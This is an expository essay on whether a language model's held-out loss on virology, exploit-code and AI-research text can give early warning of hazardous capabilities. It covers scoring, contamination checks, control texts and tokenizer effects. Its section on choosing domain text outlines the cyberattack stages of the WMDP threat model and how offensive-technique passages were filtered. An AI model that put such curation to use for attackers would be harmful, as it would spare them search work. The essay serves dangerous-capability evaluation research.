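# Domain-specific held-out loss as an early sign of hazardous capability in language models

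## Held-out loss and what a leading indicator is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Its held-out loss measures how well it predicts text that its developers kept out of its training data, and the loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that actually follow. Developers track held-out loss throughout training, mainly to check that training is working, but they could also use it to look for signs of danger. Some abilities would be hazardous in the wrong hands, such as helping with work on dangerous viruses or finding and exploiting flaws in software, and some people worry as much about models that speed up AI research. If loss on virology papers, exploit code or AI research dropped before a model could do any of these things, the drop might serve as a warning.

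### Scoring a prediction

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Pretraining, the long first phase of building a model, repeats this prediction over a vast body of text and adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability.

The score for a single token is its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 1 has a surprise of zero. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a token with probability one half has a surprise of one bit, and a token with probability one quarter has a surprise of two. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

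*N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), gives a toy model's probabilities for the sentence "i want english food", from which readers can calculate the surprises by hand. The model predicts each word from only the one before it, and it also has to predict that the sentence ends after "food". Jurafsky and Martin built it from questions that people asked a system for finding restaurants in Berkeley.

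| Token | Probability | Surprise (bits) | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| english | 0.0011 | 9.83 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Average | | 3.00 | 2.08 |

The loss on this sentence is the average, 3.00 bits or 2.08 nats per token. In general, for a text of N tokens,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

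Nearly two thirds of the total surprise comes from the word "english", because few people in Berkeley asked for English food. With "chinese" in its place, the same model has a loss of about 2.47 bits, using the textbook's other probabilities. Loss therefore depends on both the model and the text, which is why it makes sense to measure a model's loss on a particular domain.

The technical name for this loss is cross-entropy. Strictly, cross-entropy compares the probability distribution that generates the text with the one the model outputs, and the average surprise over a long sample estimates it. It can never fall below the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. Jurafsky and Martin therefore use the gap between cross-entropy and entropy to measure a model's accuracy. Nobody knows the entropy of virology papers, though, so in practice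 people can measure the loss but not the gap.

Perplexity is the loss expressed on another scale, as 2 raised to the loss in bits or *e* raised to the loss in nats. The restaurant sentence has a perplexity of about 8, as if the model had to choose among eight equally likely words at each step. On a test set from the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that sees the preceding word and 109 for one that sees the preceding two. They note that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, so comparisons between models with different vocabularies usually use bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes.

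Held-out loss must be measured on text that the model has not seen in training. If the test text was in the training data, a problem called contamination, the model gives it artificially high probabilities and the loss is lower than it should be. One defence is to use text newer than the training data, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) did in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*. They scored models on news, code and scientific papers from after each model's training cutoff. Held-out text should also resemble the intended use. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, recommend testing a speech recogniser for chemistry lectures on chemistry lectures. By the same reasoning, the test text for a hazardous capability should come from the hazardous domain, even though developers do not intend that use.

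### What a bit of loss buys

Predicting text and compressing it are the same problem, so a model's loss on a text also measures how far the model could compress it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess a passage letter by letter, and the person got 89 of 129 letters right on the first try. Shannon pointed out that those 89 letters could be left out, because an identical twin of the guesser would make the same guesses and could restore them. The better the guesser, the more letters can be left out. He also noticed that guessers generally scored somewhat worse on newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry than on ordinary literary English, which may be the earliest remark on loss by domain.

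Arithmetic coding turns the thought experiment into a working method. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the actual token, divides that slice among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final slice equals the probability of the whole text, and naming a number inside a slice of width *P* takes about −log₂ *P* bits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every token. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for a whole text. The restaurant sentence, with a total surprise of 14.98 bits, therefore fits in 16 bits, against 152 bits for its 19 characters at one byte each (leaving out the size of the model, which the receiver must already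 have). Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, stress that the equivalence also holds in reverse: any compressor, even an ordinary file-zipping program, implies a set of next-token predictions.

A model can lower its loss on unseen virology text only by learning some regularity in that text. The loss does not show which regularity, which limits its value as an early warning. The improvement might come from learning how viral proteins behave or how virologists format their references, and the loss counts a one-bit reduction the same in both cases.

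### Base models and post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does little else reliably. Developers then apply post-training. This usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good responses to requests, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. Li and colleagues used only base models for their compression tests. Base models are the natural place to measure loss because pretraining works by lowering it. Post-training has other goals, so it could make a model worse at predicting an arbitrary web page while making it better at carrying out a job.

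Held-out loss is measured on the base model, but someone who might misuse the system gets the finished product, often with access to a web browser and a command line. Any forecast from loss has to account for everything developers add to the base model.

### Why loss appeals as a warning

The plainest reason to use held-out loss as a leading indicator is that it is easier to measure than hazardous ability. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish extrinsic evaluation, which tests a model on a real task, from intrinsic evaluation, which scores it without any application. They say that only extrinsic evaluation can show whether an improvement will help with the task, but that it is often very expensive. Tests of hazardous ability are more expensive than most because someone with the right expertise has to write the tasks, build a safe place to run them and judge the results. Li and colleagues add that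 scores on such test sets vary widely with the wording of the prompt. Measuring loss takes one pass of the text through the model, with no prompt or grader.

Loss also falls smoothly as developers spend more on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the usual form of this scaling law as

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where C is the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation, and L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large C becomes. The exponent α is small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives 0.050 for computation in the best-known early fit, which had no separate floor, so ten times the computation lowered the loss by only about 11 per cent. The same textbook says that the law's influence came from its range and not from the size of the exponents: it held over many orders of magnitude, so cheap small models could forecast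 expensive large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more guarded, noting that past fits have been hard to reproduce and that extrapolation needs care. Even so, a quantity that can be forecast at all before the expensive training run starts is an attractive thing to hang an alarm on.

Finally, loss can still change while a model scores zero on a pass-fail test. Suppose a hazardous task has twenty steps, a model must get all of them right, and its chance of success is the same at each step. At 0.5 per step, it completes the task about once in a million attempts; at 0.7, about once in 1,250; and at 0.9, 12 per cent of the time. A test of 100 such tasks would almost certainly show no successes for the two weaker models, then a sudden jump to about 12 for the strongest. The surprise per step falls from 1 bit to 0.51 to 0.15, so it would reveal the improvement earlier. This example assumes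 that the measured surprise is the surprise on the steps of the task. Loss on virology papers is a different quantity, and whether it behaves the same way is an empirical question.

### Two indicators and one outcome

Two kinds of held-out loss could serve as the leading indicator. General validation loss, which every developer already has, is held-out loss on a broad sample of text, usually drawn from the same mixture of sources as the training data. Domain loss is held-out loss on text from one subject, such as virology, exploit code or AI research, and someone has to select that text. Both are meant to predict hazardous-task success, which is the score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer system through a software flaw.

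General validation loss is a serious alternative to domain-specific loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) calls it "a sufficient statistic for downstream capability", meaning that once the general loss is known, further details of how the model was trained don't help predict its performance. If that also held for hazardous tasks, there would be no reason to collect virology text.

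### Three conditions for a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measurement that moves before the outcome of concern does, early enough for someone to act. Economists look for such measurements ahead of recessions, and doctors look for something similar in blood tests. Their experience suggests three conditions that domain loss would have to meet:

1. It moves first.
2. It adds information to what developers already measure.
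3. Its false alarms are tolerable.

Domain loss is a useful leading indicator if it passes a level fixed in advance while hazardous-task success is still near zero, with time left to respond. Moving first is not enough, because loss falls from the first hour of training. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, set similar timing requirements for early warning indicators (EWIs). They wanted a signal at least a year ahead, since banks need that long to raise capital, and no more than five years ahead, since a warning that comes too early loses its political force. Two of their indicators forecast crises almost perfectly but differed in timing. The share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt was extremely accurate in the last four quarters before a crisis and got steadily worse at longer range, while the gap between credit and its long-run trend worked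 consistently up to five years out. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) describes alarms that separated failed language-model outputs from sound ones almost perfectly but rarely went off before the failure.

The requirement that an indicator add information beyond existing predictors is probably the hardest to meet and the easiest to overlook. Larger models have lower loss on nearly all text and do better on nearly every task. Across models of different sizes, domain loss will therefore correlate with success on hazardous tasks, but so will general loss and even loss on cookery books. The same problem arises in medicine. *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a review of blood tests that might predict heart trouble after a procedure to open blocked arteries, warns that a marker can be strongly and reproducibly associated with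 the outcome and still add nothing to a model that already contains age, diabetes and kidney function. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* gives the right comparison, which is between the old predictors alone and the old predictors plus the new one. Comparing an old marker directly with a new one doesn't show whether the new one adds information.

To apply this test to language models, one would predict hazardous-task success from general validation loss, predict it again from general and domain loss together, and check whether the second prediction is better on models not used for fitting. Domain loss can improve the prediction only through the part of it that general loss doesn't predict. If a loss-to-loss law, a fitted curve that gives loss on one kind of text from loss on another, predicted domain loss exactly, that part would be zero. The interesting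 models are therefore those that lie off the curve, for instance because their developers trained them on an unusual amount of biology text.

When few models are dangerous, even a fairly accurate alarm can be wrong more often than right. If 5 of 100 model versions have the dangerous ability, an alarm that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest will go off about 14 times, and 9 or 10 of those alarms will be false. Whether that is tolerable depends on the response. If each alarm triggers a more expensive round of direct testing, nine wasted rounds may be acceptable. If it halts a training run, developers will soon learn to ignore it. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* was published a year later as *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013). The published version builds its tests around the policymaker's decision and the difficulty of assessing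 the costs and benefits of intervening. The draft also recommends stable signals, since people who act slowly can make little use of an indicator that keeps switching on and off. Held-out loss should be fairly stable, but nothing in the shape of a smooth curve marks the point at which to worry.

The question is whether held-out loss on text from virology, exploit code or AI research gives earlier or more accurate warning of success on hazardous tasks than general validation loss does, at a false-alarm rate developers could accept.

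## Choosing text that stands for virology, exploit code and AI research

Before anyone can compare domain loss with general validation loss, someone has to decide which documents count as virology, exploit code or AI research. Most of the available methods come from two projects that had other aims. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, collected text to go with ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected text and questions related to biological, cyber and chemical weapons (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), so that other researchers could test ways of deleting such knowledge from a model. Put together, their work suggests five steps:

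1. Name the ability that would be dangerous.
2. List the knowledge and the steps that the ability requires.
3. Find text that contains them.
4. Remove text that the model has already seen.
5. Add control text that resembles the rest in everything but the dangerous subject.

### From an ability to a set of documents

Most virology is harmless, so the held-out text should be chosen to match something specific that a person could do with a model's help, such as getting a difficult laboratory procedure to work without the usual training. A paper on vaccine uptake and a paper on laboratory technique are both virology, but only the second has much to do with that ability.

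Li, Pan and colleagues started from threat models, which describe how an attacker would proceed and where a language model might help. Their biology model begins with an idea and moves through a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the result. Their cyberattack model has four stages: gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, delivering the attack, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. About two thirds of the cyber questions cover the second stage, because it is often the hardest, can take years against a valuable target, and produces exploits that less skilled people can reuse. A text set also needs deliberate weights for each stage, because otherwise the weights will reflect how much people have written about each one.

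To collect cyber text, Li, Pan and colleagues searched a code-hosting site by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive technique, and kept only those that scored 9 or more. They told the model to mark down licences, textbooks and lists of resources that discuss hacking without enough detail to carry it out. Filtering matters even more for measuring loss than for their purpose, because loss counts every token equally. Without it, much of the loss would come from licence notices and small talk.

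It is harder to decide how broad a domain should be. Huang and colleagues paired web pages with knowledge benchmarks, Python code with coding benchmarks and mathematics papers with mathematical ones, and loss tracked scores much less closely when they mismatched the pairs. Their Python came from popular projects, mostly in data science and machine learning, and loss on it tracked a data-science benchmark more closely than two general coding benchmarks. Similarly, loss on write-ups of website attacks might be a poor guide to a model's ability to attack operating systems. Huang and colleagues leave the automatic choice of text as an open problem, though *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write suitable text from benchmark questions.

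### What the documents contain and what they omit

Virology papers contain facts and published methods but little of the hands-on skill needed to make a method work, because their readers are supposed to have it already. A language model could therefore learn to predict the text well without learning that skill. Some practical knowledge does get written down, and Li, Pan and colleagues included questions on troubleshooting experiments, which they count as partly tacit knowledge. They also think a low score on their questions is more informative than a high one, because a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Similarly, a high loss on virology papers should give some reassurance, while a low one is a reason to run better tests.

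Exploit code is a more favourable case, because what an attacker needs is itself text. A model that predicts working exploit code well is at least partway to writing it. But a write-up usually presents the finished attack in a clean order, with the flaw already located, and mostly omits the weeks of wrong guesses, crashed programs and abandoned leads. Li, Pan and colleagues consider finding the flaw the hardest stage. Loss on write-ups therefore probably measures the ability to explain and adapt known attacks better than the ability to discover new ones.

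AI papers report results but leave out most of the choices behind them. For example, in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) use one sentence in their account of the experiments to explain how they chose their method's main setting. They tried five values on a validation set and kept 20, which worked best. A model can learn from that sentence that 20 is a good value, but not how close the others came or what the team would have tried next had all five failed. Much of a researcher's skill lies in knowing such things.

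Software and AI research leave some record of failure in version histories, bug reports and discussion threads. These might make better domain text than polished articles, but they are messy, and much of the loss measured on them would come from the mess.

### Removing what the model has already seen

Huang and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data of most of the models they studied, so they guarded against contamination by using the newest text they could get: web pages from two weeks in September and October 2023, code from June to September, and mathematics papers from that September.

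A new document may still contain old wording, since scientists reuse methods paragraphs and programmers copy code. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) could check for this in *OLMo-Detect* because they used OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They searched the training data for every run of 13 tokens in a candidate document, and dropped the document if 20 per cent or more of the runs appeared there. No candidates from arXiv, a large archive of scientific papers, passed. Papers from another academic collection did pass, with an average overlap of about 3 per cent, so the amount of reuse varies a lot by source.

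Choosing text by date also changes its subject matter. New virology papers cover new outbreaks and instruments, so a model's loss on them can be higher for reasons unrelated to its grasp of virology. Researchers who try to detect training data have run into the same problem. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that anyone can separate older seen text from newer unseen text without using the model, by working out when it was written. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) similarly finds that detection thresholds tuned with newer text end up testing for date. Text that is new to this year's model may also be in next year's training data, so developers who track loss over time have to replace the set regularly and score the older models again on each replacement.

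When nobody knows whether a passage was in the training data, an evaluator can try the Min-K% probability check, the method that Shi, Ajith and colleagues proposed. It rests on the idea that an unseen passage usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a passage from the training data contains fewer of them. The evaluator computes the probability of every token, keeps the k per cent with the lowest probabilities, and averages their log probabilities:

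$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in S_k}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where S_k is the set of least likely tokens and E is how many there are. With k at 20, the five-token restaurant sentence from the previous section has just one token in the set, "english", and a score of −6.81 nats. A model that had trained on that exact sentence would probably find "english" less surprising, and the score would be closer to zero. Scores above a chosen threshold count as evidence of exposure.

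Such checks are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the check ranks a random seen passage above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. Shi, Ajith and colleagues reported an average of 0.72, but their seen passages were old Wikipedia articles and the unseen ones covered events after 2022. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) repeated the test with seen and unseen Wikipedia text drawn from the same pool, and the AUC fell to about 0.5. Shi, Xiang and colleagues matched the two groups for date, quality and vocabulary and got 0.66 for Min-K% overall, but only 0.57 on pretraining data. The AUC varied greatly with the type of text. Averaged over the better detection methods, it was 0.50 for academic papers, about 0.6 for ordinary code, and around 0.9 for two sets of school-level mathematics problems.

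So the check can't certify that a set of virology papers is clean, and it tends to err by flagging text the model hasn't seen. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% often classifies unseen text as seen when it consists of common words. In a specialised domain, the larger worry is that a model that has learned a lot of virology will assign higher probabilities to rare virological terms, which the check will count as exposure. Min-K% is the loss on the hardest fifth of a passage, and plain loss detected seen text almost as well in the tests by Shi, Xiang and colleagues, scoring 0.65 against 0.66. An evaluator who discarded every passage with a suspicious score would therefore lose some of the signal that domain loss is supposed to provide.

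Min-K% is more useful for checking the benchmarks that loss is compared with. Huang and colleagues ran it on benchmark questions, not on their text sets, and found that Alibaba's Qwen models had probably trained on some of the mathematics problems. They left those models out of that analysis. Models could also have trained on a public test of hazardous knowledge. To check the text set, a developer does much better to search the training data directly, and one who filters hazardous papers out of that data can use them as a held-out set. Outside evaluators mostly have to rely on dates.

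### Controls and the gap

Because larger models have lower loss on nearly all text, part of any fall in loss on virology papers has nothing to do with virology. Control text is there to measure that part. Virology goes with general biology, exploit code with ordinary code in the same programming languages, and AI papers perhaps with papers from another computational field. The quantity to watch is then

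$$\text{gap} = L_{\text{control}} - L_{\text{domain}},$$

which grows when a model improves more on the domain than on its control.

Huang and colleagues published enough loss measurements to show how a gap behaves, if we treat their web text as a rough control for their Python code. A real control would match the code much more closely. The losses below are in bits per character, and the coding score is the average percentage of problems solved on three benchmarks. Llama-1 is a model family from Meta, and 7B means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

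| Model | Web text | Python | Gap | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | 0.629 | 0.379 | 0.250 | 12.1 |
| Llama-1 65B | 0.557 | 0.308 | 0.249 | 26.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.309 | 0.336 | 26.9 |

Scaling Llama-1 from 7 to 65 billion parameters lowered its loss on both web text and Python by about 0.07, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Qwen 7B has the highest web-text loss of the three models but matches the much larger Llama on Python, and its gap is the only one that stands out. The web-text control is needed because Python loss alone can't distinguish a large model from a small one that is unusually strong in code, and web-text loss alone doesn't show that strength.

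In the coding results, the two models with the same Python loss solved the same share of problems although their gaps were far apart. Llama's score more than doubled while its gap stayed flat, so an alarm based only on the gap would have missed that rise. In this small comparison, the gap indicates where an ability came from, and the domain loss is the better guide to how strong it is. A forecaster needs both the gap and the control loss, which together give the same information as the two losses. Three models prove little, and nobody seems to have tested whether the gap predicts performance on hazardous tasks better than either loss alone.

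Choosing the control text takes as much care as choosing the domain text. When Li, Pan and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from models, they built two sets of text, close to matched controls, as examples of knowledge the models should keep. The biology set samples papers from across the field, leaving out those that are on the hazardous list or contain keywords tied to it. The computing set comes from searches on subjects such as databases and operating systems. They didn't build either set for scoring loss, and in their main experiments they used general encyclopedia text instead of these sets.

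Texts should match in date, length and quality as well as subject. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues stopped matching the groups in their detection tests, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down. They also balanced vocabulary and confirmed that a simple classifier using only the words could not separate the groups. A virology set can't be fully balanced this way, because its vocabulary is part of what makes it virology.

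A control can also be too similar to its subject. If introductory virology were the control for advanced virology, a model that learned the whole field would improve on both, and the gap between them would barely change. The deletion experiments suggest that introductory and advanced virology are entangled. After Li, Pan and colleagues removed hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, an open model, its score on college biology questions hardly changed (65.3 to 64.6 per cent), but its score on basic virology questions fell from 52.4 to 22.9 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. They attribute part of the drop to using encyclopedia text as the material the model was meant to retain, so the result may exaggerate the entanglement. General biology still looks like the safer control, and a second, closer control could be added if there is enough text.

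### How much text

Huang and colleagues varied the size of their web text sample from 50,000 to 100 million characters and measured how well loss correlated with scores on knowledge benchmarks. The correlation strengthened as the sample grew and levelled off at about 3 million characters. If a scientific paper has about 40,000 characters, that is around 75 papers, which seems feasible to collect even in a narrow field.

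They tested the 3-million-character figure only on web text and knowledge benchmarks, and with models that differed widely in strength, so it would be rash to treat it as a general rule. Detecting a small change in the gap across successive versions of one model is harder. When the same team drew three separate samples of 131 million characters from a larger pool, each model's loss varied between samples by a standard deviation of about 0.002 bits per character. That is much smaller than the gaps in the table, but a 3-million-character set would be noisier. Scoring every model on the same text removes some of the noise, since an unusually hard sample is hard for all of them.

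The number of documents probably matters more than the number of characters. An evaluator learns more from seventy-five papers by different laboratories than from the same amount of text in three doctoral theses, because the tokens within one thesis share a topic, a style and often whole phrases. Huang and colleagues sampled web pages and papers as whole documents, but sampled code as segments of each project because files in the same project depend on one another. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of language-model loss across many kinds of text, found that the variation between samples shrinks steadily as the samples get larger, and recommends sizing each domain's sample so that the variation is similar across domains. The control sample should therefore be large enough that its loss is about as steady as the domain text's, since noise in either loss adds noise to the gap between them.

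Each of the earlier steps reduces the amount of usable text. There may be only a few million characters of recent virology papers that cover the right stage of the work, share little wording with the training data and come from many laboratories.

### Proxy text and the risk in the set itself

A set that did all this well would be dangerous to publish, even if all its documents were already public. Whoever compiled it would have found the documents, sorted them by stage and discarded the vague ones, which is much of the work an attacker would otherwise have to do. People in biosecurity call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

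Li, Pan and colleagues dealt with the problem by writing questions about proxies. They divided knowledge into harmless, middle and dangerous bands, and drew their questions from the middle band. Each question covered work that comes before the dangerous step, a neighbouring topic close to the boundary, or a component that is of limited use alone. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two further specialists judged whether each question was sensitive. Lawyers reviewed the whole set for compliance with US export controls.

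The approach works only if the proxies track the sensitive material. The team's reviewers had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the team kept these as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after hazardous knowledge was deleted from the models. That is encouraging, but it covers only two models, one field and multiple-choice accuracy. Loss on proxy text could still diverge from loss on sensitive text, for example if a developer filtered the sensitive papers out of the training data but left the proxies in.

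A government institute or a small group inside a company could instead keep a sensitive set private. Loss suits this better than most tests do, because the holder can publish a single number without any of the text. Secrecy also helps keep the set out of future training data. But outsiders then can't judge whether the text was well chosen, and either the text or the model has to be moved to where the other is kept. Companies guard their models closely, and the holder would have good reason to guard the text just as closely.

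Contamination adds to the work of expert review. An evaluator who avoids it by using only text published after a model's training cutoff needs new text for every generation of models, and each batch needs the same expert review as the last. Public proxy text can be reviewed more lightly, which may be the strongest practical argument for using it, even if the results are somewhat less accurate.

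## Comparing loss between models that use different tokenizers

A developer following one series of models can keep the tokenizer fixed and compare the models' losses directly. An outside evaluator ranking models from several companies on the same virology papers usually can't, because companies build their own tokenizers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) lists vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3.

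A larger vocabulary has room for longer tokens, so it splits the same paper into fewer of them. Each token then covers more text and is harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. The effect is clearest in a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability, because its loss per token is log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. That is 15.6 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary and 18 bits with Gemma 3's, so the model with the smaller vocabulary has the lower loss even though neither has learned anything.

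### From loss per token to bits per byte

The usual remedy is bits per byte, which works because the length of a text in bytes is the same for every tokenizer. If a model averages ℓ nats per token over N tokens, its total surprise is ℓN nats. Dividing by ln 2 converts that to bits, and dividing by the number of bytes, B, gives

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\ell \times N}{B \times \ln 2}.$$

*Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to compare models that read ordinary tokens with models that read one byte at a time. Suppose two models read the same text of 1,000,000 bytes:

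| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Total surprise (nats) | 500,000 | 460,000 |
| Total surprise (bits) | 721,348 | 663,640 |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.664 |

Model B's loss is 15 per cent higher than Model A's per token but 8 per cent lower per byte. With arithmetic coding, A would compress the text to about 90,000 bytes and B to about 83,000. The two models would tie per byte if B's loss rose to 2.50 nats per token.

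Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by using bits per character, which works the same way. Sun and colleagues used loss per token with each model's native tokenizer, even though they compared model families as different as Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3. The losses still tracked benchmark scores closely, but Sun and colleagues list this choice as a limitation and suggest that future work divide the total loss by the number of bytes or characters.

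### Why the distortion depends on the subject

The difference between two tokenizers varies with the type of text, so no single correction works for all text. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, so common strings become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. Schaeffer and Koyejo built a separate byte-pair tokenizer for each of several types of text. Their figures imply that, with a vocabulary of about a million, the English tokenizer averages 5.1 bytes per token on English web text, while the code tokenizer averages 3.7 on code. *Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens* (2025) points to one reason, which is that code contains many repeated pieces of syntax that have no token of their own.

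Hexadecimal strings, which are common in exploit code, show the distortion most clearly. Each digit has sixteen possible values, so a random 64-digit string has 256 bits of surprisal for any model. Splitting it into single digits gives 64 tokens at 4 bits each, and splitting it into pairs gives 32 tokens at 8 bits each. The loss per token is twice as high with pairs, but the loss per byte is 4 bits in both cases.

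Splitting indentation into more tokens lowers the average loss per token. Suppose a line of code has eight meaningful tokens at 2 nats each, preceded by eight spaces that the model predicts almost perfectly. If the tokenizer treats the spaces as one token, the line averages about 1.78 nats per token. If it treats them as eight tokens, the average is about 1.00, because nearly the same total loss is divided by 16 tokens instead of 9.

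A tokenizer whose training data rarely included TMPRSS2, a human gene that matters in coronavirus research, might split the name into four pieces. The first piece is hard to predict, but the rest become easier because the earlier pieces narrow the options. A model whose tokenizer splits the name into more pieces therefore has a lower average loss per token for the same knowledge.

These differences can distort the gap between control loss and domain loss from the previous section. Suppose two models both score 0.6 bits per byte on control prose and 0.3 on exploit code, and both tokenizers average 4.5 bytes per token on prose. On code, the first model's tokenizer averages 3 bytes per token and the second's averages 4. The gap per token is then 1.8 bits for the first model and 1.5 for the second, so the first would look stronger at exploits even though both models have the same loss per byte.

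Common strings dominate any average, and bits per byte doesn't fix this. *Paloma* therefore also reports the average surprise for each vocabulary entry separately. An evaluator could adapt this to a list of gene names or system functions, adding up the surprise over all the tokens in each name so that the result does not depend on how many tokens the name is split into.

### The tokenizer's head start

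Many researchers treat bits per byte as neutral between tokenizers. EleutherAI's guide to evaluation, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), calls it "tokenization-agnostic". Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this is wrong, again with models that have learned nothing. For such a model,

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B} \times \log_2 V.$$

For a model that guesses evenly among the tokens, a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the loss is lowest, at 3.24 bits per byte, with a vocabulary of about 24,000, and it rises to 3.93 with about a million. On code, it is lowest, at 4.25 bits per byte, with a vocabulary of about 8,300, and it rises to 5.37 with a million. This happens because building a vocabulary already involves learning from text. Common strings get their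 own tokens, so even a model that guesses evenly gives common text a higher probability than gibberish.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a score can't always have three desirable properties at once. Only the true distribution of the text should minimise it, it should depend only on the probabilities a model gives to texts, and untrained models should tie. When two tokenizers give their untrained models different predictions, the first two properties imply that those models must score differently. Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third.

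Training should make the head start matter less, but the figures for untrained models don't show how much of it remains. Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at trained models, using a 24-layer network that Clara Meister had trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents. They compared each version's bits per byte on a benchmark's text with its score on that benchmark. The correlation was +0.02 for grammar, −0.22 and −0.28 for two coding tests and −0.30 for mathematics problems, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with a proportionally higher score. On multiple-choice tests, they found that this was because most of the difference between tokenizers was in the total probability the model gave to the listed answers, and little of it was in which answer the model rated most likely.

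Huang and colleagues found a much closer relation between loss and scores, but their models also differed greatly in size and training data. Those differences are large enough to be visible despite the noise from tokenizers. A small difference in bits per byte between two companies' models is therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability. Tokenizer noise does not affect a fall in loss between successive versions of a model that use the same tokenizer. Loss-to-loss laws also seem fairly safe from it, since earlier work that Schaeffer and Koyejo cite found that they change little with the tokenizer.

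An alternative correction, the unigram-normalised loss, divides the probability of each token by how often that token occurs. Its supporters cite a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo attributed this correlation to model size, because the models compared ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters and larger models do better on both measures. When they removed the effect of size, the correlation fell to 0.057. Any test of domain loss also needs to control for model size.

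### One string, several tokenizations

Loss as normally computed also leaves out some of the probability that a model gives to a text, because it scores only the tokenizer's default way of splitting that text into tokens. In an example from *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023), the vocabulary is a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, so the string "cab" can be one token, ca followed by b, c followed by ab, or three single letters. The string's true probability is the sum over all four. If the default had a probability of 0.010 and the other three added up to 0.001, the reported surprise would be 6.64 bits instead of the true 6.51.

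The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so their probabilities can't be summed directly for a long document. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling 30 tokenizations of each passage, using GPT-2 and BLOOM, two fairly small models. The usual practice of scoring only the default tokenization overstated loss by less than 0.5 per cent in most cases, but by 0.6 per cent on Python, 1.0 per cent on C++ and up to 2 per cent on transcribed speech. Long, rare words seemed to be part of the cause. On Wikipedia, the model nearly always used the default tokenization for "amphibians" but used it less than half the time for "temnospondyls", an extinct group of amphibians.

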